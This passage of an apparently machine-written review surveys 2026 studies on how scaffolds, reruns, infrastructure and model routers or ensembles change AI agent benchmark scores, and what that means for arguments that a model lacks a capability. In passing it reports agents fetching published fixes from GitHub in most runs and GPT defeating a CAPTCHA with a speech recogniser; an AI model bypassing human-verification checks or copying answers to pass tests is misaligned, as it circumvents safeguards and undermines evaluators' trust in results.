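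Short tests rely on task difficulties estimated from other agents, and a new scaffold can change those difficulties. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used part of a benchmark to predict agents' scores on the whole. When the training data included other agents with the same scaffold, the best method for each benchmark explained an average of 90% of the variation in scores. This fell to 65% when the data included no agent with that scaffold. The predicted order of the agents lost much less accuracy, with its rank correlation falling from 0.95 to 0.92.

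Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, but says this is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. An inability argument makes such a claim and often depends on tasks that most agents fail. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which tests similar shortcuts on a suite of 5,255 items, likewise notes that many items reveal little about a given model.

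A more basic difficulty is also that the standard methods borrowed from exams assume many test-takers and few questions, while AI benchmarks often have the reverse, as Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* With only a few dozen agents, estimates of how difficult each task is can be poor even if the agents' overall scores are precise.

### What leaderboard data cannot predict

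The additive formula has no estimated effect for a scaffold that isn't in the data. Ge and colleagues exclude such cases, while Bulut treats the new scaffold as average and widens the interval. When either the model or the scaffold was new, the error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

Leaderboard results also don't determine the difficulty of tasks that no agent has solved, of which there were 27 among the 500 in Bulut's data. For these tasks, a higher difficulty estimate always fits the results better, so getting a finite estimate requires assuming that difficulties follow some distribution, such as a normal one. That assumption largely determines whether a stronger agent's predicted chance of solving such a task is 2% or 0.1%.

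Failure by the best agents is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the data from Liu and colleagues, the top ten submissions all failed the same 51 tasks. But at most 32 tasks went unsolved by all 134 submissions, so at least 19 of those 51 were solved by lower-scoring agents. Luck or lenient tests may explain some of these successes. Even so, a tester who had run only the ten best agents would have wrongly concluded that no existing agent could pass those tasks.

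These forecasts also can't identify the best configuration, because the top 30 submissions span only 8.8 points and the average forecast error is 7.4 points. Even the submissions' actual results don't establish their order. Liu and colleagues compared the 29 adjacent pairs in the top 30 and found no statistically significant difference in any of them.

The fitted distributions also don't provide the upper limit that an inability argument needs. In the SWE-bench core, the variances of the scaffold and pair effects add to 1.16, a standard deviation of 1.08 logits. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on some task in an average scaffold. If the effects of new scaffolds follow a normal distribution with that spread, the best of 100 would typically raise the chance to about 23%, and the best of 1,000 to about 40%. These figures depend on the distribution's upper tail, and a sample of ten scaffolds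 contains almost no information about it.

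## The same models run in different scaffolds under controlled conditions

Controlled experiments run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which avoids the selective pairings found on leaderboards. Two such experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, changing the scaffold altered results about as little as rerunning the same agent. In the other, Claude led GPT by 8 points in one scaffold and trailed it by 30 in another.

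### Reruns as a control

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, several tools for reading and editing files, and a way to shorten the history when it grows too long. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and included all 45 that its annotators had rated as taking at least an hour. The agents had no internet access because, in earlier trials, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of runs.

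Liu and Han also reran configurations unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

The agents also did similar work in different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means that two runs edited exactly the same files, similarity averaged 0.80 between reruns, 0.79 when the scaffold changed and 0.74 when the model changed. No scaffold was reliably better than the others on particular tasks. In 12 cases, two scaffolds got different results on the same task in both of their runs. The same scaffold did better both times in 5 of these cases, and the better scaffold changed in the other 7.

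No scaffold was consistently best. Averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between two scaffolds on the hard tasks was 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for every gap included zero.

OpenCode had the largest deficit of any scaffold with one model and the largest lead with another. With Qwen3.8-27B, it solved 70% of the 445 easier tasks, compared with 78% for Claude Code and 79% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

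### The smallest difference a test can detect

When two scaffolds run on the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which scaffold is better. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the tasks on which they disagree, and calculates how often coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven. If two scaffolds disagree on 13% of 45 tasks, the test uses about six tasks. If one scaffold solves all six, p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. If it solves only five, p = 0.22, so with six disagreements a scaffold has to solve all six tasks for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

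Larger task sets can detect smaller differences. If two runs disagree on a fraction f of n tasks, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about √(f/n). A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference about 2.8 times that size. If f is 13%, that difference is 10 points for 100 tasks and 5 points for 445. The approximation breaks down for very small sets. Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks and a similar rate of disagreement, no difference has an 80% chance of being detected, and a 13-point difference has only a 50% chance.

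Many published comparisons run each configuration once on a few dozen tasks. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three scaffolds with two models and found that the choice of scaffold changed the pass rate by at most 8 points. With 50 tasks, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The paper's evidence on cost is much stronger, because the token cost differed by a factor of 40.

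Running each configuration only once can give misleading results even on a large set of tasks. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 easier tasks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode scored 0.2 points apart. In the second run, the gap was 3.4 points and statistically significant. Over both runs together, it was 1.8 points and not significant.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much an agent's score varies between runs. The score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

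### Claude and GPT change places

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four scaffolds, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, on three sets of tasks, for a total of 66 configurations. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each pair of model and scaffold solved in its one scored run. DSH is DeepSeek's scaffold, PI is a minimal scaffold with four tools, and openJiuwen is a framework that Li and colleagues used to build a coding agent.

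| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could easily be chance. GPT's lead of 19 in PI is much harder to attribute to chance, since McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 even in the least favourable case, where the two models solved no tasks in common. The safer conclusion is that GPT was clearly better in PI and the two were close in OpenHands.

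The change in the gap, from Claude leading by 5 tasks to trailing by 19, is better established than the reversal itself. If reruns also disagree on 13% of these tasks, a change calculated from four runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 tasks by chance. The observed change of 24 tasks would still be more than four standard deviations if reruns disagreed twice as often.

Li and colleagues also report that the best scaffold changed from one set of tasks to another for four of the five models. This is weaker evidence, because some of the margins were small. On Terminal-Bench 4, the best scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each led by a single task.

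The table allows a direct test of the additive rule. We can fit average effects for models and scaffolds to 19 of the 20 results in the four shared scaffolds, then forecast the one left out. These four forecasts were among the least accurate:

| Configuration | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in OpenHands | 31% | 57% |
| Claude in PI | 42% | 30% |
| GPT in PI | 44% | 60% |
| Kimi in openJiuwen | 14% | 29% |

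Fitting the effects in logits changes these forecasts by less than five points. Over all 20 results, the additive rule in points had an average error of 7.6 points. Averaging the model's other three scores, regardless of scaffold, was more accurate, with an average error of 6.2 points. Similarly, knowing the scaffold added little accuracy on the coding leaderboards.

This is because the scaffolds' averages were close. Across the five models, openJiuwen solved the most tasks on average (21.8) and PI the fewest (17.6), a gap of less than 7 points. In both experiments, therefore, no scaffold was much better than the others overall, but the results differ on how large the effects of particular pairings can be.

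### How a small weakness ends a run

Li and colleagues read the logs to find out why some pairings did so badly. In ten matched pairs of runs, the models themselves initiated 180 of the 192 responses to errors. The models could often repair a mistake as long as the scaffold reported it to them.

In one task, Kimi had to move text in an image with the program GIMP. In PI, its command left GIMP waiting for input. PI's shell, the tool that runs commands, has no default time limit, so the run hung until the task's 40-minute deadline and failed. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the shell there stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found that its script had no command to quit GIMP, checked the output file, and passed.

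On two of the three task sets, 34 PI runs got stuck this way. GPT was less exposed because it set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls in PI. Li and colleagues report only the total number of stuck runs across all models, so it isn't clear how much of Claude's drop in PI this explains.

A rare mistake can ruin many long runs. Suppose 1% of a model's commands hang and a task takes 50 commands. The chance of at least one hang is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If each hang ends the run, a model that would otherwise solve 60% of tasks solves only 36%. In a scaffold that limits how long each command can run, a hang might waste only a few minutes. A second model that always sets its own time limits would do equally well in both scaffolds, so an evaluator could not predict the first model's drop from the second model's results or from the scaffold's average.

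OpenHands ends runs differently, by stopping an agent that repeats the same failing action. This saves money when the agent really is stuck. Kimi sometimes sent a file edit without the new text, got an error, and sent the same edit again. OpenHands stopped 55 runs for repetition, and 48 of them were Kimi runs with this fault, out of Kimi's 282 runs in OpenHands. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one run, Kimi had worked out a design for a payments program but sent the same malformed edit four times, and the run ended with no code written. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

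The third mechanism is the output cap, a limit on the length of a single response. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached it while still reasoning. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, and only one of its 52 affected runs ended at the cap. OpenCode didn't, so 34 of its runs ended there, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode trails mini-SWE-agent by 9.2 points overall, and by 4.6 points after excluding tasks on which either scaffold hit a limit.

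Liu and Han then tried to fix the problem, which tests the explanation better than reading logs does. On 73 affected tasks, 86 of 146 runs succeeded with the original cap and 99 with a cap four times as high, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue, and reran 41 tasks that had failed. The pass rate was 63% with the message and 59% without it. Since more than half the reruns succeeded with no change, many of these tasks evidently failed the first time by chance. The cap probably explains part of the deficit, but neither experiment establishes how much.

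A scaffold can also determine whether a model continues a task after stopping early. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT reached a CAPTCHA and asked the user to complete it. In PI and DSH, the run ended and scored zero. openJiuwen automatically sent GPT a message to continue working. GPT then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and finished the task. An evaluator who had used only PI or DSH could have wrongly concluded that GPT was unable to complete the task.

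### Why the experiments disagree

Li and colleagues did not repeat their runs, which explains some of the difference between the two experiments. In Liu and Han's first run with the model HY4-Preview, there was a gap of five tasks between scaffolds, but in the second run the model solved 24 tasks in all three. Several of the differences between scaffolds that Li and colleagues report might also disappear if the runs were repeated, though Claude's 17-task drop between OpenHands and PI probably would not.

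Zhang and colleagues also found large gaps between scaffolds, even after averaging four runs of each configuration. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench, MiniMax M3 averaged 63% in OpenCode and 31% in Codex CLI. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview averaged 32% in OpenCode and 36% in Codex CLI, so which model scored higher depended on the scaffold.

Task difficulty doesn't explain the disagreement well either. In Li and colleagues' data, the gap between a model's best and worst scores in the four shared scaffolds averaged 15 points on Terminal-Bench 4, compared with 9 and 10 on the other two sets. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points on Terminal-Bench 4 if its reruns vary as much as Liu and Han's did. OpenCode's most precisely measured deficit also occurred on Liu and Han's easier tasks.

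The tasks on which Zhang and colleagues found such large gaps were also not obviously harder than Liu and Han's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode scored 22% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 24% on Liu and Han's hard set.

The choice of models and scaffolds seems more important. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's average scores on the 45 tasks ranged from 15% to 27% across four scaffolds, while Kimi K2.7's ranged from 11% to 49%. Scaffolds would have seemed to matter much less if the experiment had tested only Qwen and DeepSeek. Liu and Han's models may have suited all three of their scaffolds fairly well.

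Results for a model-scaffold pairing may not carry over to a new model version or benchmark. Kimi K2.7 got its best score on Terminal-Bench 2 in PI, but its successor, Kimi K3, got its joint-worst score on Terminal-Bench 4 in the same scaffold.

How well the researchers connect a scaffold to the benchmark can matter even more. The code that connects them is called an adapter, and Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal adapter and 73% with the full one. In their own tests, OpenCode tried to download a search program at first use but couldn't because it was offline. Installing the program in advance raised OpenCode's score on the hard tasks by 11 points with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but made little difference with Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues also changed a scaffold's setup, raising OpenHands' output limit from the default 16,000 tokens to 128,000, but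 they left most other settings alone.

The budget is another part of the configuration that can create a gap between scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three scaffolds all solved about 83% of the easier tasks in their first run. Liu and Han then rescored the same runs, counting any that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as failures. Claude Code's score fell to 54%, OpenCode's to 49% and mini-SWE-agent's to 34%. The agents might have behaved differently if they had been told about the limit.

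### Noise from computing infrastructure

An agent's performance also depends on the computer that runs its commands. If the machine has too little memory, a program may crash before the agent can test it. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources (p < 0.01).

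ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the same tests, reports that up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it let agents solve problems they couldn't solve before. Resources therefore belong in the description of a configuration, along with the model and the scaffold.

Infrastructure can also remove tasks from a test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could range from 67% to 71%.

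These faults don't always affect scaffolds equally. On Terminal-Bench 4, errors in the connection to the model's provider cut off a response in 25 of 62 PI runs with Kimi. Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures and attributed the failures to PI's poor resilience. Scoring them this way is reasonable for someone choosing a product to use over the same connection, but Kimi might have scored higher in PI on a day with fewer connection errors.

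Rerunning a test with the same machines, limits and connection doesn't reveal this kind of noise. If too little memory caused a low score, the rerun would produce a low score again, and the agreement between runs would make the score look more reliable than it was.

### Do stronger models depend less on scaffolds?

Stronger models might need less help from their scaffolds. If so, scaffolds would matter less as models improved, and inability arguments would become easier to make. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study, Harness-Bench, which found that weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

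Liu and Han's results seem to support this. Claude Opus 5.5, their strongest model, scored between 93% and 95% in all three scaffolds on 391 of the easier tasks, while Qwen3.8-27B scored between 70% and 79% on the full easier set. But scores near 100% have little room to vary. Qwen's range is more than four times as wide as Claude's in percentage points, but only about a third wider in logits (0.49 against 0.36).

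Starace tested the idea directly on GAIA, the benchmark of questions that require web research. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds, with three attempts per question, and predicted before collecting the data that frontier models would show smaller gaps. One scaffold was the usual loop of reasoning and acting. Another made a plan and then carried it out. The third had separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. The table shows the gap between each Claude model's best and worst scaffolds, with the weakest model first:

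| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones, where the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. Opus scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with separate roles.

These figures leave out runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures halves Opus's gap on the harder questions, from 28 points to 14. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the loop alone. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the gaps might be different with it on.

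The results from Terminal-Bench 4 don't fit a simple trend either. GPT had the highest average score across the four shared scaffolds and a range of 11 points. Claude was second and had the widest range, 27 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest and had the narrowest range, 6 points, partly because its scores were close to zero. In logits, the ranges for Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek were 1.1 to 1.2, while GPT's was about 0.5.

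A model's overall strength is less useful for predicting how it will perform in a scaffold than specific behaviors, such as whether it sets time limits or writes valid tool calls. Training can strengthen those behaviors in one scaffold, but they may not carry over to another. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

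### Scaffolds made by the model's own developer

In Li and colleagues' experiment, models did not consistently score best in their own developer's scaffold, although that scaffold seems a natural choice for an evaluation because the developer can design it around its models. Claude scored best in Claude Code on two of the three sets of tasks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 8 points higher in OpenHands. GPT never scored best in Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored best in DSH on Terminal-Bench 4, by one task, and worst in DSH on the other two sets.

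A developer's scaffold looks worse than it is when compared with the best of four rivals, because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. Claude Code beat the average of the four other scaffolds by 5 to 8 points on all three sets of tasks, while Codex was within 2 points of the average on each. A developer's own scaffold may be a sensible default even if it doesn't show the most that a model can do.

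*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 80 private coding tasks, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50% in the open scaffold deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 56% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54% in deepagents. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that the true differences could be several points in either direction.

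Claude performed about equally well overall in the two scaffolds, but Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on 61 tasks from real codebases and 24 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test. If it is real, the better scaffold for Claude would depend on the mix of tasks.

The comparison also depends on how the tester scores runs that reach the time limit. In deepagents, 32 of Claude's 160 runs reached the 20-minute limit, but 11 of those had already produced a working solution. Arjmandi counted those 11 as successes. Counting them as failures would put Anthropic's scaffold about 6 points ahead instead of 1 point behind.

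### When several scaffolds all fail

*MedicalHarness* ran five models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the specific pairing of model and scaffold for 12%, and differences between reruns for 18%. On tasks that required calculations or searching patient histories, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. One model's answer rate varied by as much as 54 points across scaffolds. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

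The most extreme result came from 24 tasks that required using a web browser, such as resolving an insurance denial across several hospital systems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had these success rates:

| Scaffold | Success rate over three runs |
|---|---|
| Codex | 0% |
| Hermes | 0% |
| ZeroClaw | 0% |
| OpenClaw | 3% |
| Claude Code | 26% |

A tester who had used only the first three scaffolds would have seen 216 failures in a row. If every run had the same chance of success, that chance would be below about 1.4%, with 95% confidence. But the runs came from only three scaffolds, so this limit does not apply to a fourth.

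The logs would have been only a partial warning. In Codex, the runs used about a fortieth as many tokens as in Claude Code and passed none of the intermediate checks, so a careful tester might have suspected a problem with the setup. In ZeroClaw, the agent worked for much longer and passed 27% of those checks, but it never completed a task. That looks much more like a model that isn't capable enough, and reruns in ZeroClaw would only have strengthened that impression.

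## Routers, cascades and mixtures drawn from 67 language models

A system can also contain several models, so that one may succeed where another fails. The possible benefit depends on the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for pools of up to 67 models from 21 providers and showed how it limits any system that chooses among its models' answers.

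### Four ways to combine models

A router reads each question and picks one model to answer it. The router is often a small classifier trained on records of which models answered earlier questions correctly. RouteLLM, an early example, learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that RouteLLM cut costs by up to half by using cheaper models where they were good enough.

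To save money, a cascade asks a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the first answer seems unreliable. FrugalGPT pioneered learned cascades in 2023. Chen's cascade has GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passes the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagree too much. It was 11 points more accurate than passing questions along at random on the same budget.

In a majority vote, the system gives several models the same question and returns the most common answer, so two poor models can outvote a good one. Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the best model in the trio.

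A mixture-of-agents gives the models' answers to another model, the aggregator, which writes a new answer based on them. The process can repeat in several layers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested a three-layer mixture of six open models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4. The mixture won 65.1% of the comparisons. WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, won 51.3% on its own.

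Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether this gain came from the variety of models. Their alternative, Self-MoA, gives the aggregator six answers from WizardLM instead of one from each of six models. With two layers, Self-MoA won 65.7% of comparisons and the mixture won 59.1%. The original three-layer mixture had done about as well as Self-MoA, so variety had some use, but sampling one strong model gave about the same result with one layer fewer.

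Some of the mixture's models weakened it because they were much worse than WizardLM, with solo win rates as low as 25%. Across more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that a mixture's score depended more on the quality of its models than on the diversity of their answers.

Variety among models helps more when they are about equally good. Chen found that three models of similar accuracy scored 2.7 points higher on average than three answers from the best of them. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

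Models with nearly equal solo scores can differ in how well they work with an aggregator. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% and 66.4% on MMLU, an easier test of academic knowledge. With Qwen as the aggregator, six answers from Qwen gave 69.0% and six from Llama gave 71.3%. Three answers from each gave 70.7%.

### The co-failure ceiling

Routers, cascades and votes all return an answer that one of their models gave. That is enough to limit their accuracy, as two lines prove:

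- If every model is wrong on a question, every answer the system could return is wrong.
- If this happens on a share β of questions, the system can be right on at most 1 − β.

β is the co-failure rate. A perfect router, which always picks a correct model when there is one, would reach the ceiling exactly. The largest possible gain over the best single model is therefore 1 − β minus that model's accuracy.

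On 200 MMLU-Pro questions, the best of Chen's 15 models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 85.0% correctly. All 15 models were wrong on six questions (3.0%), so a router, cascade or vote that chooses among their answers could score at most 97.0%, 12 points more than Sonnet alone.

| Test | Models | Best model | All models wrong | Ceiling | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier mix of maths, science and general knowledge | 15 | 92.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 4.4 points |
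| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 85.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 12.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% | 11.2 points |
| Contest programming | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% | 9.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% | 15.4 points |

With only six failures out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for β is wide, running from 1.1% to 6.4%. Chen uses the lower end to calculate a certificate, a limit that should hold for new questions of the same kind. Here the certified ceiling is 98.9%. If Sonnet's 85.0% is treated as exact, the largest certified gain is 13.9 points.

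A developer who has already graded each model's answers can compute the certificate without further evaluation. It can show, before anyone trains a router, that one isn't worth building. It also sets an upper limit on a whole class of systems, which failed tests of a few configurations can't do. But it limits only their average accuracy on questions like those in the sample. If all the models fail on the few questions that concern a particular dangerous skill, a system that chooses among those answers will fail on them too, but new attempts by the same models might succeed.

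### Why the parts don't determine the ceiling

The union of two models follows from their two scores and how often both fail. With three or more models, a forecaster could know every model's score and every pair's error correlation and still not know β. Chen's proof uses an example that fits into four questions. Each entry below lists the models that are wrong:

| Question | Pool X | Pool Y |
|---|---|---|
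| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one. The two pools therefore have identical individual scores and pairwise correlations. But at least one model in pool X answers each question correctly, so that pool's ceiling is 100%, while pool Y's is 75%.

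The pool with the higher ceiling can do worse in some systems. If these are true-or-false questions, a majority vote is right only on question 1 in pool X, but on questions 2, 3 and 4 in pool Y. The same scores and correlations can therefore produce a majority-vote accuracy of either 25% or 75%.

Estimating β from pairs of models requires an assumption about how the models' errors are related. A common choice, the single-factor Gaussian copula, treats a model's result on each question as the sum of a difficulty shared by all the models and random variation specific to that model, both normally distributed. Chen fitted this to 67 models on 330 questions from MATH-500. It predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of questions, but they all failed on 17, or 5.2%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

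Using a separate correlation for each pair of models barely helped, raising the prediction to 2.3%. The kind of correlation mattered much more. Chen's figures use an estimate of the correlation between the underlying bell curves. Putting the ordinary correlation between right and wrong marks into the same formula would have been a methodological error that made the excess look like a factor of 32.

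Chen attributes the remaining excess to questions that every model fails. Suppose all models fail the same 5% of questions, and each independently fails 20% of the rest. Two models then fail together on 5% + 95% × 0.2², or 8.8%, of questions. Ten models fail together on almost exactly 5%, and adding more can't bring the rate below that. The bell-curve assumption has no such floor, so its forecast keeps falling as the pool grows. In Chen's data, the excess likewise grew with the pool, from none for two models to a factor of 2.5 for 67.

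The size of the excess is uncertain because it depends on only 17 questions. A mistake in the answer key can also make every model appear to fail, just as broken tasks produce zeros in agent tests. Any such mistakes among the 17 would make the true ceiling on MATH-500 higher than 94.8%. Chen reduced this risk for the programming problems by keeping only those whose reference solution passed the tests. Five of the 63 remaining problems were solved by none of the 18 models, about three times the predicted number.

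Changing only the format of the questions can also create co-failure. At least one of the 52 models tested on GPQA Diamond in the table answered each multiple-choice question correctly. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words, with five models as graders. All 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. The count falls to 3 if one grader's approval is enough for an answer to pass, and rises to 19 if all five must approve.

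Guessing probably explains part of the contrast. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only 0.6% of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a pool's ceiling look much higher than it would be in practice, on the same problems without answer options.

Models from the same provider tend to make more similar mistakes. On the easier mix, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. Chen also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. A forecast that assumes independent errors may therefore become less accurate as the models improve.

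### Why routers capture so little of the gain

Chen tested several routers on the easier mix, where a perfect router could gain 4.4 points. A simple learned router captured about 9% of the available gain, or less than half a point. Two others, both more powerful, did worse than always using the best model. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a summary of each model's strengths and asked it to choose. It sent every question to the model with the best overall score, so it gained nothing.

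The 9% has a confidence interval from −67% to 50%, so this test alone can't rule out a fairly useful router. A larger comparison points the same way, though. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best was between 10.6 and 29.4 points below a perfect router. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the strongest simply looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

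Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, which helps little when a strong model fails and a weaker one succeeds. On their benchmark of nine models, questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for about 65% of the gap between the routers and a perfect router. Increasing the training data more than tenfold, using larger text encoders and fine-tuning them raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

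The missing information may not be in the question, so Lu and colleagues suggest giving a router the beginning of each model's attempt. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes the related point that a router's failure is evidence only about the signals and learning methods it used, and doesn't prove that no router could succeed. An upper limit based on today's routers would therefore be much less secure than the co-failure ceiling.

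Researchers also disagree about what causes the gap. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) attributes most of it to differences between kinds of task, which a router should be able to recognise. But Lu and colleagues found that routers still fell far below the ceiling within single domains such as maths.

### Luck in best-per-question comparisons

Part of the apparent gain from a perfect router is sampling noise. Suppose two identical models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and a tester runs each once. At least one will be right on about 75% of the questions. Choosing the better result on each question seems to add 25 points, but a router that must choose before seeing the answers can't do better than 50%.

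Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured this effect in five versions of one 7-billion-parameter model whose training differed only in the random seed. Each version attempted each of 240 geometry problems 16 times, and covered a problem if it succeeded at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version.

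They then shuffled the right and wrong marks among the five versions on each problem, which removes any real specialisation. The gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they instead used half the answers to choose the best version and the other half to score it, the gap was only 2.0 points.

These versions were nearly the same model, so one would expect noise to explain most of the gap. When Cakiroglu and colleagues trained versions more heavily on two different datasets, the gap was 5.4 points, clearly larger than the 3.2 that shuffling would produce. More of the gap can also remain when the models differ from the start. In *VidRouteBench* (2026), a study of video generators and their settings, 47% of the advantage from choosing the best option for each prompt remained when the scores came from a second random seed.

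Lu and colleagues found much less noise in their nine language models. When they took ten answers per question from each model and counted a question as solved only if most were right, about 93% of the gap between the best router and a perfect one remained. Fowler and colleagues also took ten answers per question from each of 21 models, on 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question appeared to give an average score of 89.4%, or 88.8% after a correction for luck, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark.

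Luck therefore inflates the gap most when models are similar and each one answers only once. But a lucky answer is still correct, and a system that can check answers can make use of it. Fowler and colleagues estimated what a judge that never makes mistakes would add:

| System | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Best model for each task, one attempt | 49.0% | 49.1% |
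| One attempt by every model, perfect judge | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| Ten attempts by every model, perfect judge | 74.2% | 77.5% |

Real judges make mistakes, so these figures are upper estimates. But many programming tasks come close to having a perfect judge, because anyone can run the program and see whether it works. The system in the last row is expensive, at about $123 per Terminal-Bench task compared with $2.61 for the best single model.

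The co-failure ceiling thus depends on how many attempts each model gets. If a developer certifies a ceiling from one answer per model, a user who can ask again could exceed it.

### Systems that can exceed the ceiling

The proof fails if a system can return an answer that none of its models gave. Suppose a program needs two functions, and one model gets only the first right while another gets only the second right. Both programs fail, so the co-failure rate on this task is 100%, but a system that combines the two working functions succeeds.

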